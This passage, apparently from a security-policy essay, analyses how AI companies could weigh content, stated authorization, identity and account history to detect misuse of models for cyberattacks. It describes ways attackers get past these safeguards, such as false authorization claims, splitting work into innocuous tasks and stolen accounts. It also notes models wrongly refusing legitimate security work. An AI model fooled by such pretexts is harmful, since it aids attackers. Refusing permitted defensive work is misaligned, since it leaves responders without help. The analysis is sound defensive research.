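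| Verified identity | Medium; the price of a vetted account is unknown | Before the request, if the user applied in time | Freelancers, newcomers, people in excluded regions | Medium to high |
| Behaviour over time | Medium to high | After many requests | New accounts; responders who replay attacks or process large logs | High, but lower if the customer holds the data |

A false claim of authorization takes one sentence to write, and it worked for both GTG-1002 and the attacker using the developer's Claude. Wording is nearly as easy to change. The requested output is harder to disguise, because an attacker who disguises a request as one for a timeline gets only a timeline. GTG-1002 partly got around this by splitting up the work, but it had to build software to do so. An attacker has to steal or buy an account to fake an identity. GTG-1002 would probably have had to slow down or spread its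 work across more accounts to fake ordinary behaviour, losing some of the speed it gained from using AI.

Part of this order reverses when signals are ranked by how soon the model can use them. It can use the content of a request and the user's claims immediately, while the user's behaviour is most informative after the model has already helped. Vetting causes no delay for someone who already has approval, but a responder who applies during an emergency may wait days.

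Content failed most clearly as a signal in the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the security team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, so the blocks came from Anthropic's safeguards, even though Anthropic lists such work as benign. Stated context also failed as a signal for some students at the cyber defence competition, whose requests were refused more often when they claimed authorization.

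The privacy ratings depend mainly on what the company has to keep. The company can check content without storing it. A user's stated purpose may reveal a client's name or an undisclosed break-in. Vetting can require identity documents, and vetted users usually have to accept data retention. Monitoring requires a record of the conversations.

### Signals that fail together

Combining signals can compensate for their separate weaknesses, but a single stolen account can defeat several at once. The thief gets the owner's verified identity and good history, and perhaps project files that make a false explanation convincing. Multiplying the signals' likelihood ratios can therefore make the combination look stronger than it is.

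Suppose a company checks identity, history and context, and each check alone passes 90% of legitimate users and 10% of attackers. If 8% of attackers use stolen accounts that pass all three checks, the other attackers pass each check only about 2% of the time, since the overall rate for attackers is 10%.

| Checks passed | Attackers | Legitimate users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |
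| All three, if independent | 0.1% | 73% | 0.0014 |
| All three, with stolen accounts | 8% | 73% | 0.11 |

When attackers can use stolen accounts, passing three checks is no better evidence of innocence than passing one. A fourth check that stolen accounts also pass would slightly weaken that evidence, because the 8% would stay the same but only 66% of legitimate users would pass all four checks. The ratio would rise to 0.12.

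Wrongly assuming independence can change whether a company blocks a request. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 10 and a flag on the content has a ratio of 950. A company that assumes independence calculates a combined ratio of 1.3 and answers the request. The correct ratio is about 104, so the company should block it.

Several signals can also be wrong about the same legitimate user. An incident responder who opens an account in the middle of an emergency has not been vetted, has no account history, and uploads a file full of attack commands. Even a rule that blocks only when all three signals look bad would block this responder.

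An additional check helps most when a thief with stolen access can't pass it. Before answering a dangerous request, the company could ask the user to touch their physical security key again, which a thief with only a copied token couldn't do. It could also ask the customer's security team whether an incident is open. Combining signals that fail for different reasons is also useful. GTG-1002 used a pretext and harmless-looking tasks, but these didn't hide the scale of its activity.

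### Measurements that would rank the signals

AI companies could start by recording, for each account they have banned, what every signal showed and how much harmful help the model had given by the time that signal pointed to an attacker. But banned accounts overrepresent the attackers that current monitoring catches, which would make behaviour over time look like a better signal than it is. Logs recovered independently of the AI companies have less of this bias, because the companies' monitoring didn't select them. OALABS Research worked from logs on a hacked server that the attacker was using, and Biasini at Cisco Talos studied prompt logs from attackers' own machines.

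The results should include the share of attackers who pass each pair of checks. In the example above, that share would be 1% if the checks were independent and 8% if attackers used stolen accounts. Companies would need the same figures for incident responders, including those with new accounts.

The signals also need testing against people who know how they work. Testers could receive a fixed budget and a description of one signal, then report how much time and money they needed to defeat it. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, already does something similar for content. It scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It tests how models respond to requests, so it can't rank identity checks or account monitoring.

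To test planted text, researchers could submit the same malware with and without the text to each company's classifiers and count the additional blocks. If about 300 independent runs produced no additional blocks, researchers could be 95% confident that the text works less than 1% of the time. The fairest way to rank the signals would be to give attackers time to adapt, then compare how much harmful help each signal prevents at the same rate of false refusals for responders.
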